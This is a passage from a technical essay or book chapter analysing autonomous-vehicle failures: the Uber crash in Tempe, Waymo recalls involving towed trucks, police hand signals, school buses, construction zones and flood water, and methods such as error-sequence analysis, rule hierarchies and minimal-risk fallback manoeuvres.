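| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicyclist | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicyclist | Along the next lane to the left |
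| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicyclist | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the software gave her a new label, it had no tracking history and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software wrongly predicted that she would travel up the road beside the car rather than across in front of it, because it expected vehicles and cyclists to keep to their lane. Keeping her history might therefore not have been enough without a better rule for predicting where she would go.

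At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. Three-tenths of a second later this was no longer possible, and the software began its one-second wait before emergency braking. The wait ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator took hold of the steering wheel almost at the moment of impact and braked only afterwards. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

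With the wait and Uber's braking limits, the car needed a little over 60 metres to stop, a distance that takes about three seconds to cover at 45 mph. A correct prediction at any time in the first two seconds after the radar detected her would have left enough room. For those two seconds and most of the next two, the software treated her as a stationary object or as traffic in the next lane.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving, relying on the human operator instead. Uber did this because its radar could interfere with Volvo's, and because Volvo hadn't designed the brake module to choose between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product,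 but even a much weaker result would mean that Uber had removed a useful layer of protection.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the ADS as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising operators ineffectively and having no adequate means of dealing with complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The investigators attributed these failures to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The previous autumn, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator,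 but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's impairment, her crossing away from a crosswalk and weak oversight by the state of Arizona.

Very little of this was a malfunction. The sensors detected Herzberg in good time and the Volvo's brakes were sound. The only possible malfunction was the constantly changing label. Uber's engineers chose to discard tracking history, to treat unknown objects as stationary, to wait a second before braking, to limit the braking and to disable the factory system. Its managers chose to put only one operator in the car and not to check on her. She broke a clear rule, but her job depended on hours of unbroken attention to a car that seldom needed any. Uber had a camera pointing at its operators and could have used it to find out whether they sustained that attention.

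Uber later revised its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second wait. It then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, the software recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. Because Uber had revised the software in response to this crash, the result proves little about how it would handle others. But it is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to save the pedestrian.

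### A towed pickup in Phoenix

A driverless car can track an object without interruption and still predict its movement wrongly. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix had minor collisions, a few minutes apart, with the same pickup while a tow truck was pulling it. Waymo found that its software had predicted the pickup's movements wrongly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, according to Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole*. Waymo said at the time that the pickup was facing backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. The company recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024, according to Techopedia's *Waymo Issues Software and Mapping Recall Following Phoenix Collision*.

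Prediction software commonly assumes that a vehicle will travel in the direction it faces, because wheels don't roll sideways. The assumption is useful when a parked car is about to pull out and has no motion to measure yet. It fails for a towed truck that doesn't face the way it is moving. Waymo hasn't published the rule its software used, so it is an inference that this assumption was to blame. The word "persistent" does indicate that the pickup pointed the wrong way in every frame, so a filter that smooths out brief errors would not have helped. The second collision also shows how a fleet can repeat an error. The second robotaxi ran the same software as the first, whereas another human driver might have judged the odd-looking truck differently.

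### The officer in Austin

A driverless car has to remember instructions as well as objects. Waymo's recall 26E087 followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line, but cross traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from Waymo's defect filing with NHTSA, as summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

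Waymo had already sent NHTSA a crash report in May. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) gives only the month, but it almost certainly describes the same collision. According to the report, the Waymo car was heading west in the rightmost lane in Austin at 10:01 a.m. The other car was travelling south and entered the intersection because an officer directed it to. The Waymo car slowed to yield, and the two cars' front corners hit each other. The report lists the Waymo car's speed as 8 mph and no injuries, although both cars had to be towed. It describes how the Waymo car "came to a stop and, after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection", but doesn't mention an officer's stop signal or a blocked view. Someone who read only the May report could think the Waymo car had just misjudged a gap in traffic.

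TecnoAndroid concludes that the system kept no memory of the gesture. That is the most likely explanation, but at least two others are possible. The software may have stored the stop signal and then cancelled it under a bad rule, such as one that ends an instruction when the intersection clears. Or the car may have stopped for the cross traffic and never acted on the gesture. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports Waymo's statement that the car followed the officer's directions, which counts against this last explanation.

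On the first explanation, every part could have met its specification. Perception reports the gestures of officers in view, and this officer is out of view. The planner follows the gestures that perception reports, and it receives none. The specifications don't require any component to retain the officer's instruction while the officer is out of view.

To do that, the software needs a stored state, meaning a value that stays as it is until a defined event changes it. Coasting is the wrong model for this. An officer's position becomes less certain with every second behind a truck, but the instruction to stop doesn't weaken with time. A usable record would contain the instruction, the lane it applies to, the officer who gave it and the events that can end it. Suitable events might be:

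- an officer signals the car to go;
- the officers have left and the traffic lights are working normally again;
- a remote assistant who can see the scene confirms that the car may proceed.

The car needs some rule for ending an officer's instruction to stop, or it would keep waiting after the police had left. The rule can't treat an empty intersection as the end of the instruction, because the officer may be holding the car back for traffic that it can't see. That is apparently what happened in Austin, where the other driver was also obeying an officer. A time limit is useful for prompting the car to ask for help, but it would be dangerous to let the car go just because the time had run out.

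The software also needs a rule for deciding whether to accept an instruction. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. Storing a false instruction makes the mistake of accepting it worse, because the car continues to follow it after the impostor is out of sight.

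The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and includes both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's ADS (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo began sending out corrected software in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. The press accounts that give these dates don't describe Waymo's new rule for ending a stop or how often the updated cars follow it. The update may well have fixed the problem, but outsiders have no measurement to confirm it.

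### Finding the dangerous sequences

In both Tempe and Austin, errors that were harmless for a moment became dangerous over several seconds. Error-sequence analysis is meant to identify such patterns before they cause a crash. In the version Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose, engineers start with what the car should do, such as brake for a stopped vehicle, and apply guide words like "no", "less" and "more" to list the ways it could go wrong. They then simulate how large each deviation must be, and how long it must last, to cause harm, since braking slightly too little may only make the car stop a metre late.

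To trace a dangerous deviation back to errors in the modules, the engineers use the weakest precondition, a computer science term for the broadest condition on a program's inputs that guarantees a given result. Here the result is the hazardous behaviour, and the condition describes all the error sequences that cause it. When the exact condition is too hard to calculate, the engineers use a broader one, so the analysis flags some harmless sequences as dangerous but still catches all the dangerous ones.

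A hypothetical example shows why consecutive misses matter more than the average miss rate. A car travelling at 15 m/s comes within detection range of a stopped van 60 metres ahead. It needs about 26 metres to react and brake, and it should stop about 4 metres short of the van. That leaves 30 metres, or two seconds of travel, so a detector running at 10 frames per second can miss the van in the first 20 frames and the car can still stop in time. If the misses continue, the car will stop too close to the van or hit it.

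Suppose the detector misses 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses 20 particular frames in a row is 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible. But suppose the misses cluster, because whatever hides the van in one frame is usually still there in the next. If the overall miss rate is still 10 per cent and one miss follows another with probability 0.9, the chance of missing all 20 frames is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1 in 74. A test that reported only the miss rate would give both detectors the same score.

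Which patterns of missed detections are dangerous depends on the rest of the car. If the planner releases the brakes whenever the van goes undetected, short gaps add up, so engineers need to limit the total time without a detection. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use this total as one of their examples.

The method depends on the analyst thinking of the right kind of error. In Tempe, an analysis of missed detections would have found little, because the software detected Herzberg repeatedly, and the danger came from changes in how it classified her. In Austin, an analyst concerned only with not hitting the officer would have considered losing sight of the officer for a few seconds unimportant. Czarnecki and Kuwajima demonstrate their method on an automated speed-control feature, a much smaller problem than a city intersection with police in it.

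### Checks, hidden road users and better scores

One way developers can protect continuity while the car is driving is a temporal consistency check, which compares each new output with the previous ones to detect physically impossible changes, such as a person vanishing in the middle of an empty road or a vehicle becoming a bicycle and then a vehicle again within a second. When a track ends although nothing is hiding the object, the check can keep the track active or make the planner slow the car. It would probably have reacted to the changing labels in Tempe. But it tests only whether the outputs agree with each other, so the towed pickup would have passed, because the software was wrong about it in the same way throughout.

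Many newer perception networks take several past frames as input and learn what to remember. This can let them keep track of an object through a brief gap in detection, without a hand-written time limit. But engineers can't identify where the network stores an officer's instruction to stop, or the rule that determines when that instruction no longer applies. Waymo's architecture keeps explicit lists of objects, so it could also keep an explicit record of such instructions.

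Occlusion reasoning estimates what might be in the places the car can't see. When a person walks behind a van, the software extends her coasting track to everywhere she could have reached. If the car never saw her, it has no track to extend, and the software must infer from the van's presence that somebody might be behind it. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck and injured a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into the fifth-generation ADS, which it estimated was in 3,067 vehicles.

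No tracker could have helped until the child came into view, so the car's speed before then mattered most. Assuming a half-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s² (these are not Waymo's figures), a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph. To stop within 5 metres, it could be going no faster than about 12 mph. Slowing to 12 mph beside every parked car would make a robotaxi intolerably slow on most streets, but it seems reasonable outside a school at the start of the day. Whether the car should have been going slower is more a question about the planner's rules than about perception.

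The scores that engineers use to compare trackers can hide all of this. A common one, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), is

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) ÷ (true objects, added up over all frames)

An identity switch occurs when the tracker assigns an object's track to something else or starts a new track for the same object. If a pedestrian is visible for 100 frames and the tracker misses her in three and switches her identity once, a score that counts each miss and each switch as one error is 0.96, even if the switch happens just as she steps in front of the car. Newer scores, such as HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), penalise lost identities more heavily, but they also treat a pedestrian on the far pavement and one in the car's lane alike.

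A system-level metric instead measures how perception errors affect the driving. Engineers can run the planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the objects that perception reported, and count only the errors that change the plan. Mislabelling a parked van then has no effect on the score, while losing a single object's velocity can have a large one. However, the score depends on the planner as well as on perception. A very cautious planner will make poor perception look good, and engineers have to repeat the test whenever they change the planner, so a supplier of perception software would probably still want the older kind of score in its contract.

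### Phantom objects

Each of these protections makes the car more likely to react to something that isn't there. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list unintended hard braking as a hazardous behaviour because the vehicle behind may run into the car. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after two test vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into the back of them. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 to correct the software. Uber's engineers therefore had reason to worry about unnecessary braking, although their one-second wait was a bad way to prevent it.

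Track confirmation is the usual defence against false detections, and it works well when they are random. If a false detection appears at a given spot in 5 per cent of frames and a real pedestrian is detected in 90 per cent, a rule that requires three detections in five frames confirms the false detection about once in 860 attempts and the pedestrian 99 times in 100. But this calculation assumes that each frame is independent. A reflection in a shop window, or a life-sized photograph of a person on the side of a bus, can reappear in every frame and pass any test of persistence. To reject these, the car needs a different kind of evidence, such as a lidar measurement showing that the "person" is flat.

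Confirmation also takes time, and how dangerous the delay is depends on what the car does meanwhile. In the earlier example of a car that couldn't stop in time, it held 40 mph for 1.8 seconds before braking and hit the pedestrian at 23 mph. Suppose instead that it brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², as soon as the detector reports something, and brakes at the full 6 m/s² only once it has confirmed the track and planned its response. It then stops about two metres short of her. If the detection turns out to be false, the car has lost between 5 and 6 mph by the end of the one-second confirmation, and the driver behind can usually cope with that.

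A gradual response suits objects better than instructions, because a car can't partly obey an officer. If the software wrongly retains a stop signal, the car waits at the line and traffic builds up behind it. This is normally much less harmful than driving into the intersection, so the software should keep the car stopped when in doubt, but the delay becomes serious if an ambulance is stuck behind it.

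## When functions that work separately produce the wrong manoeuvre

A car can perceive a scene correctly and still make the wrong manoeuvre because two of its functions require different actions. Software engineers call this a feature interaction. A feature is a piece of software that meets one requirement, such as keeping a safe distance or letting an ambulance through. Features interact when together they produce behaviour that none of them produces alone, and the interaction is harmful when that behaviour is unsafe.

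Telephone engineers ran into this problem decades ago. When a second call arrives on a busy line, call waiting plays a tone, while call forwarding sends the call to another number. Each feature works on its own, but if a subscriber has both, the exchange needs a rule for which takes priority.

A car's features can conflict in many ways. *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Vogelsang, 2017) analysed the software architecture of a real automotive system and found that at least 85 per cent of its features depended on each other. This was only one system, and most of the dependencies are presumably harmless, but its developers mentioned a need for more precise specifications of how features interact.

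Engineers can't test every combination of features. Thirty features that can each be on or off give 435 pairs, but more than a billion combinations. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) describes a way to narrow the search. Engineers take a combination that produces the bad behaviour and switch one feature at a time. If the behaviour is no longer certain to occur, that feature was a necessary part of the cause.

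### How a planner ranks its goals

A planner compares several candidate trajectories and picks one. Often no trajectory satisfies every goal, so the planner needs a way to weigh the goals against each other.

Many planners score each candidate manoeuvre by a weighted sum, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, where each c measures how badly the candidate does on one goal and each w is the weight of that goal. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest total, so a large gain in comfort or progress can make up for a small loss on another goal.

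Ranked rules don't allow this. In the method of *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the planner compares two trajectories by the highest-priority rule each one breaks. It prefers the trajectory whose rule is less important. If the rules are equally important, it prefers the smaller violation, and it considers lower-priority rules only to break a tie. In an example from *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), another vehicle blocks the lane. The planner stops behind it because keeping its lane ranks above keeping up its speed.

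Designers may not want to rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines a rulebook as a finite set of rules with a partial ranking, in which designers can rank one rule above another, treat the two as equal, or leave them incomparable. According to *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), the self-driving company nuTonomy had about 15 rules in its production code. The paper estimates that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rules for rare cases such as not scaring farm animals.

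A network can also learn the trade-off from recordings of human drivers or from people's judgements about which of two manoeuvres is better. Nobody then writes down a weight or a rank, so engineers have to test the network in scenes where two goals conflict to find out how it ranks them.

However the planner ranks its goals, its choice depends on the information it receives from earlier stages. Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and can either wait or drive on. In this constructed example, the planner chooses the option with the lower penalty. Passing the bus carries a penalty of 60 points. Waiting carries 2 points for the delay plus 100q points for blocking a priority vehicle, where q is the probability that the car is in such a vehicle's way. The car therefore waits as long as q is below 0.58.

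| Prediction software | q | Cost of waiting | Cost of driving on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.10 | 12 | 60 | Wait |
| New version | 0.70 | 72 | 60 | Drive on |

The bus, the street, the weights and the planner's code are the same in both rows. A large enough weight would make a cost work like a top-ranked rule. If passing the bus cost 1,000 points instead of 60, the planner would wait whatever the prediction, because waiting can never cost more than 102.

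### The school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in its defect filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles with the fifth-generation automated driving system.

The ADS already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The driverless software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the ADS sometimes determined that a car stopping or stopped for a school bus was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo states that the behaviour appeared only with the August release.

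| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the behaviour |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events identify the behaviour and develop a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out the fix as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule |
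| 5 to 17 November | All affected cars receive the hotfix; the last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the filing |

Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on the hotfix, and another 18 to finish installing it. Waymo reported no collisions. On 24 November, a week after the installation was complete, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

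The conflict required both the courtesy features and the new prediction method. The courtesy features had been there before August without causing this behaviour, and the prediction method's mistakes could have done little harm at a school bus if no feature had acted on them. Waymo describes the remedy as a change of priority, not a correction to the prediction method. The updated ADS no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a bus that is showing its signals. This makes the car safer even when the prediction is wrong.

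On this account, the recall is mostly a system-level failure. The courtesy features relied on the assumption that a car should move if it seems to be blocking a bus, which was false for a bus that had stopped to let children on. An outsider can't rule out a component failure as well, because the new software misjudged what these buses were doing and Waymo hasn't published how often its specification allows that.

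The filing probably doesn't account for every bus that a Waymo car passed. Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had happened before the increase. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine from May 2025 to January 2026, starting three months before the release. Austin's school district counted 20 from the first week of classes in August to early December. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* (2025), Waymo claims only that a software issue "contributed" to the incidents.

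In the Atlanta event that led NHTSA to investigate, the car may not have seen the bus's signals. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the left side, past the stop arm. *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus* (O'Kane, 2025) reports Waymo's explanation that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign. If so, the car could have driven on without any conflict between its functions. NHTSA dates this event to 22 September, the date of the first event in Waymo's filing, but the two descriptions differ enough that they may concern different cars.

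Waymo's cars also passed school buses after the hotfix. In one case, described by the NTSB, the car did so after the remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. NHTSA later opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)).

### Why separate tests can miss a regression

A regression is a fault that a software change introduces into something that used to work. Engineers check for regressions by running the new version through scenes the old version handled and looking for anything that got worse. Waymo hasn't published the tests the August release passed, but tests of the separate parts could easily have missed the problem.

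A new version of the prediction software can make fewer errors overall but more in a particular situation, which engineers can't see from the overall score. Suppose they test two versions on 10,000 recorded encounters, 50 of which involve a school bus with its signals on. The old version misjudges 800 encounters, none of them with a school bus. The new version misjudges only 500, but 20 of those involve a school bus.

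The courtesy feature can also pass its own test. Its developers simulate a car blocking a bus and check that the car moves. Since nobody has changed the feature, they may see no reason to repeat the test. Even if they repeat it, they may use predictions saved from the old software, so the feature is never tested against the new software's mistakes.

To find the conflict, engineers have to run the new prediction software and the planner together in a scene with a stopped school bus. The test must also run long enough, because in Waymo's description the car slows or stops first and drives on later. A simulation that ended two seconds after the car stopped would record a success. The test should count as a success only if the car stays stopped until the bus has turned off its lights and pulled in its stop arm.

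Engineers need many such scenes to catch rare behaviour. If a release makes the car drive on in one encounter out of 1,000, a test with 500 encounters has a 61 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Engineers would need about 3,000 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. The fleet reaches that number quickly, because it meets school buses thousands of times a week, according to Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Blad. The time of year may have made the problem harder to catch. A release dated 20 August probably went through its last road tests while many schools were closed, so the test cars would have met few school buses.

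In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for all relevant tests and their results, including the measures Waymo uses for "prediction performance" (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020, with the reason for each, and for an explanation of the ADS's decisions in each potential violation.

### Construction zones and flood water

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 also involved a car's priorities, but in both there is evidence that recognition fell short too.

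The first concerns freeway construction zones and covers 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026; current version submitted by Waymo on 2 July), Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Nothing in Waymo's account of these six events suggests a conflict between goals. But the road authorities had planned the closures, so a correct map could have kept the cars away even if they missed every sign. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of and response to closures.

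On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes in a different way, by driving between the cones that separated those lanes from the open one. Waymo attributes this to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" to not recognising the construction zone. It doesn't name the hazards, but one could be a slow truck. A planner that ranked construction zones too low might then choose the empty closed lane beside the truck as the safest way round. Because Waymo writes "and/or", we can't tell how many of the seven cars detected the zone and entered it anyway, so this part of the recall is at most partly system-level.

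The remedy addresses both explanations. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote assistants do more when a car enters a zone. The company notified NHTSA of the recall on 12 June, started updating cars on 16 June and finished on 29 June. NHTSA's letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), still describes the remedy as under development. Cars entered construction zones again in the autumn, which led to the California freeway ban that CBS News reported and to another recall (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

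On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3791 robotaxis* (2026) reported that the water swept the car into Salado Creek. Waymo's recall covers 3,791 vehicles, and the company describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads.

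Waymo hasn't explained why the car didn't stop, but a reasonable-looking cost function can produce exactly this behaviour. Suppose the planner chooses the speed v, in mph, that minimises

(40 − v)² + 2pv²

where p is the probability that the water is impassable. The first term penalises driving more slowly than the traffic, since somebody might hit the car from behind. The second penalises entering deep water at speed. The total is lowest at v = 40 ÷ (1 + 2p). If p is 0.5, the car enters the water at 20 mph, and if p is 1 it still enters at about 13 mph. It never stops, however certain it is that the water is impassable. Both penalties make sense, but blending them produces a compromise that is worse than stopping. The planner needs a separate rule, or a very large fixed cost, for entering such water at any speed.

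Waymo's first response did not change this trade-off. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing a final remedy. The interim restrictions depend on someone predicting the flood. Later that month, a passenger in Atlanta described her Waymo driving into a flooded road at normal speed, in a storm that Waymo said had flooded streets before any official flash-flood advisory (AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026)). Because the car didn't slow down, it probably hadn't recognised the water, in which case better priorities alone wouldn't have helped her.

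| Events | Recognition | Priorities | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | Cars slowed or stopped, then misjudged what the bus was doing | Getting out of the way outranked staying put | Mostly system-level |
| Phoenix ramps (26E035) | Cars missed closure signs | No conflict reported | Cannot be told without the specification for signs |
| Bay Area lanes (26E035) | Cars may have missed the zone | Other hazards may have outranked the zone | Partly system-level at most |
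| San Antonio flood (26E026) | Car detected possibly impassable water | Slowing won over stopping | System-level if the planner met its specification |

### Looking for conflicts before release

Developers can look for such conflicts in simulated scenes, in the rules themselves, or in the car while it is driving.

*ScenicRules* (2026) is a benchmark for the first approach. It scores a planner in a set of scenarios against ranked rules, grouped under safety, compliance with road rules, predictability to others, progress and passenger comfort. A developer could run a set like this before every release and compare the scores rule by rule, to catch a new tendency to pass stopped school buses even if progress had improved. The test finds only the conflicts that occur in its scenarios, so someone has to think of including a stopped school bus.

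A formal check works on the rules and doesn't need a scenario. Let S mean that a stopped school bus is showing its signals, I that the car is impeding a priority vehicle, and G that the car drives on. The two rules are:

- S ⟹ not G
- I ⟹ G

A program called a solver can search for a situation in which no action obeys both rules. Here it immediately finds one, when S and I are both true. Checking every pair is easy. nuTonomy's 15 rules make 105 pairs, and 200 rules would make 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three.

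Deciding which of the reported conflicts matter is harder. The planner acts on an estimate of I, which can be wrong, so a useful check has to include situations that are impossible on the street but possible in the software's model of it. An engineer would therefore be wrong to dismiss this conflict just because a bus that has stopped for children isn't trying to go anywhere and the car can't be impeding it.

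*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (2019) presents a logic for analysing conflicts between two vehicles, such as one merging onto a crowded highway and another already on it, and for explaining how each conflict arises. It takes incomplete and contradictory information into account. Two functions in one car can conflict in a similar way, though the paper doesn't study that case.

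No search before release will find every conflict, so some researchers want the software to resolve conflicts as they occur. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) proposes relaxing the conflicting requirements until the features can work together, and evaluates this on four features of a simulated drone. In the school bus example, the software might relax "get out of the way now" to "get out of the way once the bus turns off its signals". The designers would have to specify which requirements the software may never relax, because otherwise it might relax the duty to stop for the bus instead.

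The same paper mentions a simpler method, in which the software compares the actions that different features request and selects the one considered safest. If the designers treat the lowest speed as safest, the car waits for the bus and stops before the flood, but it would also stop on a railway crossing.

### Fixed priorities and their exceptions

The railway crossing illustrates the main objection to a fixed ranking of rules. If designers ranked "never pass a school bus that is showing its signals" first, a car that had just driven onto a crossing when a bus ahead turned on its lights would have to stay on the tracks. *ScenicRules* gives less extreme cases. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above road rules, so that it can drive against traffic, and a car with weakened brakes has to keep a greater distance than usual.

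Strict ranking also lets a tiny gain on a higher-ranked goal outweigh a large gain on a lower-ranked one. If clearance from parked cars outranks progress, a trajectory with one extra centimetre of clearance beats another that saves ten minutes. Designers can set a threshold, so that any clearance above half a metre counts as enough, but choosing that threshold takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a weight in a cost function.

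The natural solution to the railway crossing problem is to have the car wait for the bus unless the car is on the tracks. Such exceptions are necessary, but the software has to recognise when each one applies. Waymo's courtesy features in effect worked as an exception to the school bus rule, and a mistaken prediction triggered it. A long list of exceptions could bring back the original problem.

Some exceptions are riskier than others, though. A car can usually establish reliably from its map and position that it is on a railway crossing, but whether it is impeding a bus depends on the bus driver's intentions, which its software can only estimate. It seems reasonable to let only well-established facts override a rule that protects children, and to use estimates of intentions to decide between less important goals. Under that policy, the new prediction software could have made a Waymo car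 yield unnecessarily to a city bus, but it couldn't have made the car pass a school bus.

Someone still has to decide which rules rank highest. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* argues that regulators, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability after a public debate, and that manufacturers should fill in the rest. This would at least put the most important rankings in writing, so outsiders could check them for conflicts. It would not settle how a particular car recognises the situations they apply to.

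Waymo's freeway remedy may need an exception. The new software gives construction zones more weight relative to other hazards, which is right when the other hazard is a slow truck. If a truck is about to hit the car and the only free space is behind the cones, entering the closed lane may be the better choice, provided nobody is working there. Waymo hasn't published how the updated software chooses in such a case. If the rules forbid every option, designers usually make the car slow down and stop.

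## Fallback and minimal-risk manoeuvres

Fallback is what the ADS or a person does when the ADS cannot continue normally. A robotaxi's ADS has to do this itself, often with a part unavailable or with poor information about what has just happened. Slowing down and stopping carries risks, as any driving manoeuvre does, because the car can injure someone while doing it or come to rest in a dangerous place.

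### Minimal risk and low risk

Under J3016, fallback begins when a failure affects the car's driving or when the car leaves its ODD. It should end in a minimal-risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal-risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the car to that condition. Brettin and colleagues quote a 2022 European Union regulation that describes the manoeuvre as "aimed at minimizing risk in traffic".

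UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, has a similar rule. The car starts the manoeuvre if the driver ignores a request to take over, or after a severe failure. The original version of the regulation had the car slow to a stop in its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². Stopping in the lane works better for a Level 3 car, whose driver can move it afterwards, than for a robotaxi.

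A minimal-risk manoeuvre is the least risky option a car has at that moment, but it may not be low-risk by the standard of what society will accept. Suppose a car develops a power fault on a bridge with no hard shoulder. Stopping in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash, and driving on to the end of the bridge carries a 1 in 200 chance. Stopping is the minimal-risk choice, but if regulators would accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance, the risk is still 100 times too high.

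Brettin and colleagues reserve the term "safe state" for a state that poses no unreasonable risk, and they point out that a minimal-risk condition may not qualify. They also argue that a car that brakes without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe.

### Choosing a manoeuvre

The ADS first has to detect that it can't continue. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 possible reasons. Some are failures within the ODD, such as a crash, a dead sensor, a lost radio connection or a sudden bank of fog. Others arise at the edge of the ODD, or from events that the designers never considered.

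The reason for a fallback affects what the car can still do. If it has lost a side camera, it can steer and brake but may not be able to change lanes safely. After a collision, it may be unable to identify what it hit or detect where that object is now.

The ADS then chooses a manoeuvre. ISO 23793 distinguishes a straight stop, a stop within the lane and a stop on the road shoulder. A partly impaired car can also continue slowly to a better place to stop. The assumptions in the table are based on what each manoeuvre involves, not on the wording of a standard.

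| Manoeuvre | What must still work | What it assumes about the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | The road ahead is straight and clear, and drivers behind can stop in time |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, steering, lane detection | Other drivers can see the car and get round it, and nobody urgently needs the lane |
| Pull over | The same, plus sensing to the side and an accurate position | There is free space at the edge, and nobody is in the way or under the car |
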